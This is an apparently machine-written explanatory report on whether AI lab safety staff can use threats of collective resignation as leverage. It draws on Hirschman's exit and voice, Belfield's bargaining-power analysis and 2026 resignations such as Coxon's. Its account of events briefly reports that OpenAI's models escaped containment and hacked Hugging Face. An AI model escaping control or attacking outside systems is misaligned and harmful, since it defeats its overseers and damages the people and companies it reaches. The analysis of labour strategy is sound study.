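# Threats of Collective Resignation as Leverage for Safety Staff at AI Labs

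## What a threat of collective resignation is and why safety staff might need one

A collective resignation threat is a statement by a group of employees that they will leave together unless their employer meets a demand. People who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in such threats because they might give employees leverage over AI labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. Each of these companies employs safety staff, who work mainly to reduce the risks of its AI systems but rarely have a vote on what it builds or releases. In the best-known collective resignation threat, most of OpenAI's employees said in November 2023 that they would leave unless the board resigned. That threat was a response to the dismissal of the chief executive and included no demand about safety.

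In an ordinary case, a researcher tests a model a few weeks before its release and finds that users can talk it into helping with a dangerous task. She thinks the safeguards are too weak and asks for a delay. Her manager agrees and passes the objection on. The capabilities staff, who mainly work on making models more powerful or releasing them, answer that the risk is small and that a competitor will release something similar within the month. The executives hear both sides and release the model on schedule. Nobody has broken a rule. The researcher can object again next time, but she will have no more influence than before.

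AI labs are companies, so management makes the final decisions. Directors appoint the chief executive, executives decide which models to train and when to sell them, and everyone else works under their instructions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the labs as businesses with profit motives and deep ties to the wealthiest corporations. In the same article, Hilton, a researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls that he was fairly well insulated from the commercial side, but thinks this has probably changed.

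Labs have internal checks, such as OpenAI's safety panel, led by Zico Kolter. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy non-profit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was cautiously optimistic about the panel, provided that it could hire staff and play a robust role, but that some of OpenAI's commitments could "just be the words on paper". Even if a panel can bind executives, its members act on their own judgement, and safety researchers can only advise them.

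Advice can fail even when executives believe it. In September 2026 The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on staff at several labs who were urging their top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Many of those executives already agreed that the technology was risky. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, they feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting that the company would decelerate alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended, which is a weaker commitment than slowing down alone. Better arguments are of limited use with executives who accept the risk but have decided that stopping would damage their companies too much. To change that decision, staff would need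 some way to make continuing more damaging to the companies.

### Inside influence and its missing step

From roughly 2015 to 2022, many people who feared the consequences of AI went to work at AI labs because of the inside-influence argument, which holds that they would do more good by shaping a lab's decisions than by staying out. They reasoned that the labs would exist with or without them, and that a lab would presumably take more care if some of its staff were worried.

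The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It published the eleven answers it received in *Anonymous advice*, which seems to date from 2022 or early 2023. One contributor held that having more people with the right concerns inside a lab would help build the political will there to deal with safety. Another thought that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing the norms of their field and organisation, more than through their research. In a later career review, 80,000 Hours itself gave the chance to shape a lab's approach as a reason to work at one.

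Others in the collection rejected this argument. One wrote that capabilities work mainly hastened catastrophe, and that this far outweighed any influence on colleagues. The same contributor pointed out that conscientious people also affect the culture by refusing such work, and that they give up this effect by joining. The contributor who hoped for political will also warned of value drift. A person might join a lab to learn, make friends among the researchers, come to admire the systems, and end up thinking the risk overblown without having heard any argument for that view that they would once have accepted. On balance, this contributor favoured taking a capabilities job to lobby from within only if the job was very senior.

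Even if worried people join, keep their views and speak up, management may not listen. Only one of the eleven contributors came close to explaining why it would, and did so in passing. This contributor wrote that employees are part of an organisation's "conscience". They should spend nearly all their time doing their jobs well, because criticism counts for far more from a high performer, and they should avoid financial or psychological positions that would make it too hard to change jobs. The contributor was thinking of an individual's career, but a whole group of employees who followed this advice would have much of what they needed to threaten collective resignation, because their departure would be more damaging to the organisation and they would be able to leave.

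*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were scarce and each therefore had a lot of power. The paper takes its account of bargaining power from labour economics. A party has more power the more the other side would lose if they failed to agree, and less power the more it would lose. By that measure, a safety researcher who can only advise has almost no power, because management loses nothing by ignoring her.

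### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how customers, members and citizens respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. His later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve the relationship through communication. At an AI lab, exit means quitting, and voice covers anything from a worried memo to a public letter.

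The theory this report examines starts from Hirschman's point that voice has more force when the listener knows the speaker could leave, even if the speaker never says so. If an employee could never leave, her employer would have no reason to act on her complaints beyond their merits. Once she leaves, though, she can no longer criticise the organisation from within, so her ability to leave helps her most before she uses it. Hirschman was also struck by how seldom officials resign over policies they oppose, which gives sceptics of resignation threats some support.

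Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice. Boycotters withdraw in order to change the organisation, and they promise to come back if it changes. Belfield records a case from April 2018, when fifty signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was working with an arms company on autonomous weapons. The institute soon made clear that it would do no such work. The case is weak evidence about what would happen at the labs, because the signatories were outside collaborators who did not risk their salaries, and the institute could satisfy them with a statement.

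### Petitions, walkouts, resignations and threats

Discussions of staff pressure at AI labs often conflate four kinds of action, which differ in what employees risk and what the lab could lose.

In a petition, employees ask for something and stay at work whatever the answer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a July 2026 petition asking the United States government to help prepare for a slowdown in AI development. Senior executives signed it along with their staff, so it was almost certainly not meant as a threat to them. A smaller petition, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was addressed to the companies. Its signatories, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be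 failing to act on them. They asked the labs to let them speak more widely, but did not threaten any penalty if the labs refused.

A walkout or strike goes further because employees stop work, though they keep their jobs and mean to return. About 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for one day in November 2018 to protest sexual harassment. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, outlines a much longer stoppage based on a conditional pledge. The pledge would take effect only if at least a set number of employees from each leading lab signed it. Every signatory would then stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months. They could do this without resigning, either by taking unpaid leave or by coming to the office and doing only safety work.

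Someone who resigns in protest loses their job and often money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. Such departures can influence opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit publicly in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that in the following days, staff at several labs pressed their executives for a pause, and senators from both ends of American politics called for investigations. But Anthropic could not have kept Coxon by making a concession, because he had not offered to stay in return for one.

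In a collective resignation threat, a group of employees says they will resign unless the lab does, or refrains from doing, something specific. The demand may concern a decision the lab is already considering, or it may set a red line, an action described in advance that would trigger the resignations. If the lab complies, the members stay and keep their say within the lab. If it refuses, they must either resign or go back on their word. Any petition becomes such a threat once the signatories add that they will otherwise leave.

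Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, drew a similar distinction when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the week of Coxon's resignation. The coalition aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether they should leave too, and that those who stayed should ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

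### Six links

A threat of collective resignation can have a lasting effect on what a lab does only if six conditions hold, and people disagree about each of them.

1. **The lab depends on these people.** Belfield argued in 2020 that organisations in the field relied on highly skilled workers, could not easily replace them and could not carry on with a skeleton crew. He was writing about AI researchers and engineers in general. Whether the same holds for safety staff is much less clear, since a lab might manage to ship a model without the people who test it for dangers.

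2. **Enough of them care about the same demand.** The 1,200 signatures of July 2026 look like agreement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an admiring commentary on the statement, traces the breadth of support to careful drafting: people could sign if they wanted the groundwork for a future intervention, even if they thought it too early to intervene. How many would have signed a demand to halt a particular model is another matter.

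3. **They can coordinate.** Staff at the labs already talk across company lines, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to the dozen employees behind the September 2026 report. Talking is easier than committing. Each person may be willing to resign in a group of two hundred and unwilling to be one of five, and nobody can tell beforehand which group it will be.

4. **They would really leave.** Many hold unvested equity, company shares that they lose if they go before a set date. On the other side, Belfield cites a survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers overall. The survey was small, and it dates from 2019, well before the labs were preparing to sell shares to the public.

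5. **Management believes them and yields.** A credible threat is one that its target expects the group to carry out if refused. Belief is only half of this link. Executives may be quite sure that forty people will go and still prefer to lose them, if the concession would mean falling behind a competitor.

6. **The concession lasts.** A lab can postpone a release, wait for tempers to cool and go ahead in the spring. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew a military contract to which its staff had objected, and by August the same workforce was protesting against a secret project for a censored Chinese search engine. If the staff must renew the threat for every decision, they need to stay organised and willing to leave for years.

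The chain breaks if any link fails, so modest doubts about each one add up quickly. If each of the six had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Assuming independence is artificial and probably too pessimistic, since a group that has visibly organised itself is easier to believe, and a lab that cannot spare its staff has more reason to keep a promise to them. Weakness in one link can also weaken others. If few people would really leave, others will be slower to commit, and management will have less reason to take any of them seriously.

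## The view that scarce talent gives staff a veto

People who think that staff can bind a lab's decisions argue mainly that skilled AI researchers are too scarce for a lab to risk losing many of them. Hassabis, then running DeepMind, relied on this claim in his remark about researchers voting with their feet. Tiernan Ray quoted him on the technology site ZDNet, in an article about a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (2019). In the passage that Belfield reproduces, Hassabis urged researchers to "not work with companies that have outcomes you don't agree with", and gave as his reason that "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

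Employers usually have reason to play down how much they need their staff, which makes this admission more believable. But it also suited Hassabis, since a lab with a reputation for responsibility gains recruits when researchers choose employers by their values. He was also talking about individuals deciding where to work, and did not suggest that a group of them might make a demand.

### Belfield's five factors

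Belfield developed the idea into an argument the following year, giving bargaining power as one reason why campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019 had sometimes succeeded. He drew on the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who argue that each side's strength depends on what both would lose if talks failed. Staff therefore have little power if their employer can easily replace them or if they cannot afford to leave. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five factors that decide how much power workers have, and Belfield assesses AI staff on each.

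Belfield first argued that management at an AI company would soon feel the effects of a dispute because its services need constant maintenance, whereas a mine can sell from its stockpile during a strike. He added that the large technology companies sold mainly to the public, so they were more sensitive to bad publicity than a firm like Palantir, which relies more on large clients. He counted the product as a factor in the staff's favour and expected little change. By the same reasoning, a lab that earned most of its money from businesses would have less to fear from bad publicity.

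The way AI companies made their products also favoured staff, because it relied on skilled workers who were hard to replace. Belfield thought this could change if companies did less research and spent more of their effort applying known methods, because they could then manage with less-skilled workers.

Belfield thought the structure of bargaining favoured employers. Many technology workers had enough savings to go without pay for a while and could find similar jobs elsewhere, but few belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements often kept them from speaking publicly even after they had left. Four years later, the current and former staff who asked for a "right to warn" were still complaining about such agreements. Belfield thought offers of legal or financial help from outside groups might help slightly and new union laws could help more.

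Belfield's evidence that AI talent is scarce varies in quality. He cites a 2019 estimate from the company Element AI of between 22,400 and 36,500 people in the talent pool, and a 2017 estimate from Tencent's research institute of 300,000. The highest figure is about thirteen times the lowest, so the two organisations were presumably counting different kinds of people. A lab could not tell from either estimate how many outsiders could replace a team that had just left. Pay is better evidence. The New York Times reported in 2018 that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and Belfield reasonably concluded that supply was not meeting demand. Still, a lab that will pay half a million dollars to fill a post might not cancel a product worth billions to prevent a resignation.

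The last factor is commitment to collective action. Belfield rated staff's willingness to leave, or to threaten to, as fairly high. He pointed to several people who had publicly quit over their employers' projects, and to the British survey of technology workers, some of whom had left over harmful products. That survey is weak evidence, because only some of its few respondents worked in AI. If there had been fifty of them, the 16% who had left would be eight people, and sampling error alone would allow a true figure from about 8% to 29%. The question was also about leaving, not about making a joint threat. Someone who has moved to a more congenial employer has shown that she can bear the consequences of leaving, but not that she would announce her departure in advance, attach a demand to it and wait for her colleagues.

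Belfield found three factors in the staff's favour, one fairly favourable and one against them. He then named two conditions that could change the result.

One was the supply of talent. The British government was paying for 1,000 doctoral places, and American computer science enrolments were rising at every level. A doctorate in machine learning took about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so the extra researchers would start to arrive in the mid-2020s. Other things being equal, they would weaken every researcher's bargaining position. But demand might grow as fast or faster, and Belfield did not claim to know whether it would.

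The other was cohesion. Most of the researchers who had protested together had met at the same few academic conferences and absorbed the same norms. A much larger workforce might not share those norms, although Belfield thought that university courses in AI ethics could make the next generation more engaged. He also explained the campaigns' success by describing AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority and shared beliefs about their subject. Such a group persuades people partly because its members agree, so if they contradict each other in public, they lose some of that authority as well as their ability to act together.

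### Staff as a veto player

Belfield makes a bolder claim in an appendix. In political science, a "veto player" is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea, holds that the status quo is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart and when each group among them is more united.

Belfield applies this to military AI in the United States, where the players are the government, the management of the AI organisations, and their employees. In 2020 few American AI organisations were researching autonomous weapons for the government. The government and several managements wanted to change that, but on Belfield's account they could not do so without the employees, many and perhaps most of whom objected. He suggests that the government and the companies had seen this as a matter between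 themselves and were unprepared for the staff protests. He rates the staff's position cautiously, noting that there were only three players, that their views were far apart, and that he did not know whether the employees would stay united.

The model assumes that the work cannot go ahead without these particular employees' consent, which a sceptic would dispute. If management can hire willing replacements, or the government can take its contract to another company, the objectors have no veto. Belfield's case for calling them veto players therefore depends on his argument that they are hard to replace.

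The veto model is also hard to apply to safety staff. A veto protects the status quo, and in Belfield's example the status quo was that most AI researchers did not work on weapons, so they could win by refusing. AI labs normally train and release increasingly capable models, so staff who want a pause need to change the status quo, which a veto does not help them do.

A defender of the veto model could reply that every new AI system is a change, because it does not exist until staff build it. This reply is strongest for a training run that has not started and needs the objectors' own labour. It is much weaker for a finished system awaiting release, when the safety researcher has already done her tests and can withhold only her future work.

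### Who made the argument before 2023

In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) gave the clearest statement of this view after Belfield's. They distinguished workers' direct influence through their own design choices from their indirect influence through persuading or pressing management. They argued that workers with computer science and engineering skills in AI were hard to hire and to replace after a dismissal, so management "may be more inclined to accept their demands". They also observed that tactics tend to be more effective when they require more commitment from workers and carry more risk of reprisal. By that reasoning, a resignation threat should be among the more effective tactics, though they did not discuss one.

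Like Belfield, they thought this power could fade. It would weaken if there were more graduates, or if demand fell because AI stopped improving or the public rejected it. They added that a larger workforce would find it harder to organise and agree. But more people would be available to solve the technical problems of making AI serve the public, so someone who cares about safety might welcome an end to the shortage even though staff would lose their leverage.

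The examples cited for this view show that scarcity was not enough by itself. In 2018 Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company to abandon its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Hundreds of Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and about 6,000 signed a letter against the use of AI for oil extraction. None of these groups got what they asked for at the time, although Google, which was hiring in the same labour market, gave way in 2018 over a military project to a letter with fewer signatures than the one about oil. Amazon did stop selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, after IBM had done the same and during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. These cases don't directly test the scarcity argument, because the letters were petitions and many of the signatories probably had more ordinary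 skills than an AI researcher. But if scarcity explains the success at Google, it is unclear why it did so little at Microsoft and Amazon.

Others only implied the argument. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Jade Leung (2019) argued that companies were better placed than governments to lead AI governance, and that self-interest would push them to do so responsibly. As an example, she said the then-recent backlash against Google, Amazon and Microsoft mattered to those companies because "they lose consumers, users, employees". She did not say that staff could use the threat of such losses to bargain.

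Leung was doubtful when a questioner remarked how odd it was that rank-and-file engineers were setting so much policy. She recalled being "pretty skeptical" in a talk a few months earlier about how far technical researchers inside companies could affect strategy, and she did not know how much hope to draw from so few cases. She said some companies cared about these questions, while others did not and could get away with it. Belfield credits his picture of employees, management and government as three separate actors to a 2018 talk by Leung, apparently the one she recalled. If so, Leung doubted that employees had much power when she gave the talk he drew on.

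The 80,000 Hours contributor who called employees part of an organisation's conscience also came close to this argument by saying that criticism from a high performer counts for more. That advice depends on the performer's value to the employer, but the contributor did not mention scarcity or suggest acting as a group.

### A dozen researchers threatening to walk

The labs' demand for the best researchers grew faster than the supply from universities, which partly answers Belfield's question about supply. In June 2026, after two prominent researchers had left Google, Hassabis called the job market "ferociously competitive", according to Semafor, which compared the leverage of individual researchers to that of star athletes. Two months later, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman, current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that rivals such as Meta and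 Microsoft were luring people away with large cash offers. The comparison with athletes only partly supports the case for a staff veto, since a star can use that leverage to get a better contract or a different team but seldom to change the rules of the sport.

The evidence on cohesion is more mixed. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, repeats Belfield's case that AI workers have bargaining power, but adds that their resistance, particularly to military work, seemed to have lessened in recent years. Reis also describes a common perception that such workers have little incentive to resist because they are skilled, mobile and relatively free in what they do. If that perception is right, scarcity both supports and weakens the theory, because workers who can easily find another job have less need to organise in their current one. Staff have since signed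 the cross-company petition of July 2026 and formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, so the decline Reis described may have been temporary.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the boldest statement of the scarcity argument in November 2026, while encouraging safety-conscious staff to organise. In response to the worry that employers would crush them, he argued that the worst labour disputes occur where an employer can dismiss everyone who organises and hire from an endless supply of substitutes. He thinks workers in that position need legal protection, but AI researchers hardly do because there are so few of them. If a dozen of the top researchers threatened to leave, he writes, it would not matter whether the law required the company to bargain, because "the AI company will want to negotiate".

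Alexander says good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable and worth, by his rough estimate, tens of millions of dollars each, so companies are already reluctant to fire dozens of them at once. He predicts that firing researchers for striking would probably make national news and do the company great harm. American law lets a company replace strikers and then decline to take them back, but Alexander thinks this hardly matters when the company cannot find enough replacements. Although he is mostly discussing strikes, the reasoning should apply at least as well to resignations, since a striker may return, while someone who has resigned may be working for a competitor within weeks.

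Alexander cites no case in which a dozen researchers made such a threat, so his claim is a prediction. It also falls short of a veto, because a company that wants to negotiate may offer money, a larger safety team or a month's delay instead of dropping the model. Whether it drops the model depends on whether losing the researchers would hurt it more than losing the model, and Alexander estimates only the first loss. A dozen people worth $30 million each would come to $360 million. The threat of losing that much might well persuade a company to appoint independent evaluators. It is much less clear that it would stop a release on which the company's revenue for the year depends, unless losing those people would also delay the next model.

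The claim is also about top AI researchers, and management may not count safety staff among them. According to Alexander, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking information about its experiments, accusations he believes were false. He tells the story to show why staff need an organisation. It also suggests that the company did not regard those three as irreplaceable, although they were far fewer than the dozen he has in mind and had made no joint threat. Safety staff who want the leverage he describes would need to recruit some of the capabilities researchers the lab is most afraid of losing, or be such researchers themselves.

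Alexander expects the leverage to be short-lived. Belfield worried that new graduates would end the shortage, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum mentioned that AI might stop improving. Alexander instead worries that AI will improve enough to do the researchers' work, perhaps beginning as soon as 2027. He urges staff to act soon because "they may never have this amount of leverage again". If executives also expect to need their researchers much less in two years, they have a reason to concede something now and withdraw it later, or to keep the talks going until the threat has lost its force.

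## The view that the threat is empty or defeats itself

Sceptics can accept that skilled researchers are scarce and still expect a resignation threat to fail. Their case mostly concerns what happens if management refuses and the group has to leave. If leaving would waste the group's influence or help the people it opposes, management can work that out too and has less reason to give way.

### Resigning uses up the leverage

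An employee's ability to resign helps her most before she uses it, because she can use it only once. If the lab does something worse a month after she leaves, she can no longer threaten to resign over it.

Any group that threatens to resign and then backs down also loses credibility. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, managers think a group is equally likely to be firm or hesitant. A firm group would leave nine times in ten if they refused its demands, and a hesitant group only one time in ten, so they put the chance of losing the group at 50%. They refuse, and everyone stays. By Bayes' rule, the managers should now think there is only a 10% chance that the group is firm, and an 18% chance that it would carry out a second threat (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1).

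The best reply uses the same arithmetic. If the group had left, and managers assumed that the remaining staff were the same sort of people, they would put the chance of a second group carrying out its threat at 82%. By leaving, the group would have lost its own leverage over the lab but given its colleagues some. A group of sixty might plan for this by having ten members resign at once while fifty wait to see what management does. The reply's weakness is that it assumes those who stay resemble those who left, when the people most willing to resign probably left first.

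### Reasons to stay that grow as things get worse

Some people who threaten to leave would never do it, and Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* explains why they might sincerely think they are right to stay. A customer who changes her brand of toothpaste no longer suffers if the old brand gets worse. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman called harms of this kind public evils. If the official also believes that the policy would be worse without him, he has another reason to stay each time it deteriorates. Hirschman thought such a person finds it harder to leave the longer he waits.

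Hirschman's example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. He drew on James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in that administration and described how it tamed its critics. A doubter could become the recognised dissenter, who argued his case at meetings and so felt that he had done his duty. His colleagues knew in advance what he would say and could discount it.

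A safety researcher might threaten to resign over a reckless release and then stay. Quitting the company would not protect her from a dangerous AI system it builds, and her managers may like having her there as evidence that they hear both sides. She can always let this release pass by telling herself that the next model will be more dangerous and the lab will need her then. If management expects her to reason like this, her threat is empty even if she is sincere.

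A whole company can reason in the same way. Coxon wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). On that view, the more dangerous AI becomes, the more important it is that Anthropic stays in the race.

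Hirschman partly defended the officials who stayed. He argued that when a powerful state can bring disaster on everyone, it helps to have some enlightened people inside when the crisis comes, even if they stayed only because they lacked the courage to leave. But this defence depends on their speaking up at the decisive moment, and he expected too many people to stay quiet for too long. Safety staff who stay can make the same defence on the same condition. They can make that condition easier to meet by writing down beforehand what would make them leave.

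### The worried leave and the others stay

Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so the firm loses the critics most likely to make it improve. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about its direction. If 100 of them resign and only a tenth of their replacements are worried, the worried share of the staff falls from 20% to 11%. Management then has a workforce that objects less, which makes up for some of the skill it has lost.

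An essay on Coxon in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, predicts that worried researchers will disappear from the labs as more of them ask why they are there if they cannot reduce the danger.

This objection assumes that staff stay equally concerned when colleagues leave. A resignation can make those who remain more willing to speak, as two of Coxon's colleagues did within a day or so of his post. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, concern is common among the senior staff who hire and train everyone else, and a few dozen resignations could not easily remove it from a lab. But this is one safety researcher's impression of his colleagues, and their concern may not be worth preserving if it never leads anyone to refuse anything.

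### Rivals gain what the lab loses

People who leave a lab usually keep working in AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. Fortune (2024) described his new role as "basically the same job" and took the move as a sign that a company's commitment to safety was becoming important in the competition for staff. Brookings notes that AI staff also regularly leave to start their own companies, sometimes in competition with their old employer. The best-known example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

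A lab has more to fear from a resignation threat if a competitor is ready to hire the people making it. But if those people think the whole industry is moving too fast, joining a competitor would only help another company go faster. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Within months he had concluded that Anthropic was racing as well.

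The objection has little force for people who think one lab is more careful than the rest. They want that lab to gain staff from the others, so a threat to join it is consistent with their aims as well as painful to their employer. People who distrust every lab would have to promise to leave the field, or at least to stop working on capabilities. That would avoid strengthening a rival, but it would also remove the part of the threat that most worries the employer, and far fewer people would be willing to promise it.

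### Safety staff may be the easiest to lose

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that he had often seen how hard it was for people to live up to their values. In a statement to CNN (2026), the company thanked him for his research and pointed out that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Companies tend to play down departures, so the statement does not prove that he was easy to replace, but it shows how easily a lab can respond to a single safety resignation.

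A joint resignation would be harder to dismiss than an individual one. But safety staff are the ones who ask for delays, and an executive who sees them mainly as an obstacle might welcome their departure.

Brookings considers the risk of losing staff "potentially fatal" for AI labs, but even very senior people may be less essential than that suggests. In the week that Sharma left, two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit within 24 hours of each other, leaving only half of the founders. At least five other employees announced that they were leaving too. Meanwhile, xAI was merging with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to form the most valuable private company in the world. The case is weak evidence of how a lab would cope with a sudden mass departure, because the founders did not all leave at once and CNN could not establish why the latest two had left.

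The best reply is that labs need safety staff for commercial reasons. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, had led the writing of the safety reports it published with each major launch. A company that lost everyone who could write such reports, or test the models they describe, would find it harder to reassure customers and regulators. The Algorithmic Bridge expects companies to try to keep their worried researchers for the sake of appearances. Fortune suggested that top researchers of every kind may also leave if they think their employer is on a dangerous path.

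Robinson's case supports only part of this reply. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary, and that AI companies should learn from the layers of backup at nuclear power plants. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson answered that OpenAI was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These may be good measures, but the company presented them as work already under way and conceded nothing to Robinson. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra, its flagship model, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. At least on that occasion, the results of safety work did more to stop a release than a resignation did.

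### Leaving in public

Some people who doubt that threats work think worried staff should leave and say why. A threat puts pressure only on the employer, whereas a public resignation also informs governments, investors and voters, who could put pressure on every lab at once. A resignation also needs no agreement among colleagues, and management cannot defeat it by calling a bluff. Hirschman similarly argued that because people cannot escape public evils by leaving an organization, those who leave should resign in protest and keep fighting from outside.

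Coxon's resignation is the strongest evidence for this view. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal. He accused both of his employers of irresponsibility and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduced in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers worded their public statements carefully to sound reasonable but admitted their fears in private.

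In Axios's *Scoop*, Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

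By the time Axios reported this, his post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic employee wrote in a private group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public". Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon issued warnings of their own.

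On the Saturday after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis also supported him. But in November Anthropic went public, soon after releasing a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and its sister model Sol. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, lists these releases and also reports Coxon's pledge to donate his equity.

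It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and staff at several labs had begun meeting to discuss what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated such incidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention two days before Coxon resigned. Zvi called Coxon the "tipping point" in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, but in *The Curve Bends You* he credited the change of mood to the Hugging Face incident, Coxon and surrounding events. The second account fits the order of events better. Coxon probably made it easier for senior colleagues to say publicly what they already believed, but the evidence that he changed what any lab built is much weaker.

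Others may not be able to repeat his success. When Robinson resigned a few weeks later, he opened his public warning by admitting that such announcements had become "something of a cliché". He still got an essay in *The Atlantic* and a long podcast interview, but each resignation is less surprising than the one before. A person who resigns without making a demand also lets the company decide what would count as an answer. Coxon seems to have seen a use for demands, because he urged researchers still at the labs to consider using the moment to insist on different conditions.

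### Whether to quit or stay

By the autumn, people who agreed about the danger were arguing over whether everyone should follow Coxon. Scott Alexander objected to the pressure to quit in "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, countries and employees who take the danger seriously must stop even if others carry on. On this view, employees would have to quit whether they worked on capabilities or safety, and even if they thought their company morally better than its competitors.

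Alexander wants a global pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen, so he wants to preserve a fallback. In this fallback, Plan C, the more careful companies stay ahead of the others and use their lead to make their systems safe. That plan depends on having worried people inside those companies. Alexander argues that if they all leave, they will help the campaign for a pause at most a little and ruin the fallback.

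In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi accepts that a global pause may well fail, that much of the remaining hope rests on the fallback plan, and that this plan would suffer if everyone followed the advice to quit. But he thinks one more resignation could help both plans, because people who quit major labs while raising the alarm attract attention that a pause would need. He also argues on moral grounds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway.

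The defence of one more resignation does not apply to a collective one. If two hundred worried researchers carried out a threat to leave a careful lab together, the effect on that lab would be roughly what Alexander fears. They might get far more attention than Coxon did, but they could not claim that their departure was too small to affect the fallback.

How much this matters depends on how likely the fallback is to work. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander said a really good version had a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Worried staff could lose a great deal by leaving a careful lab if Alexander is right, but they lose little if Habryka is right, since their presence would not have saved it.

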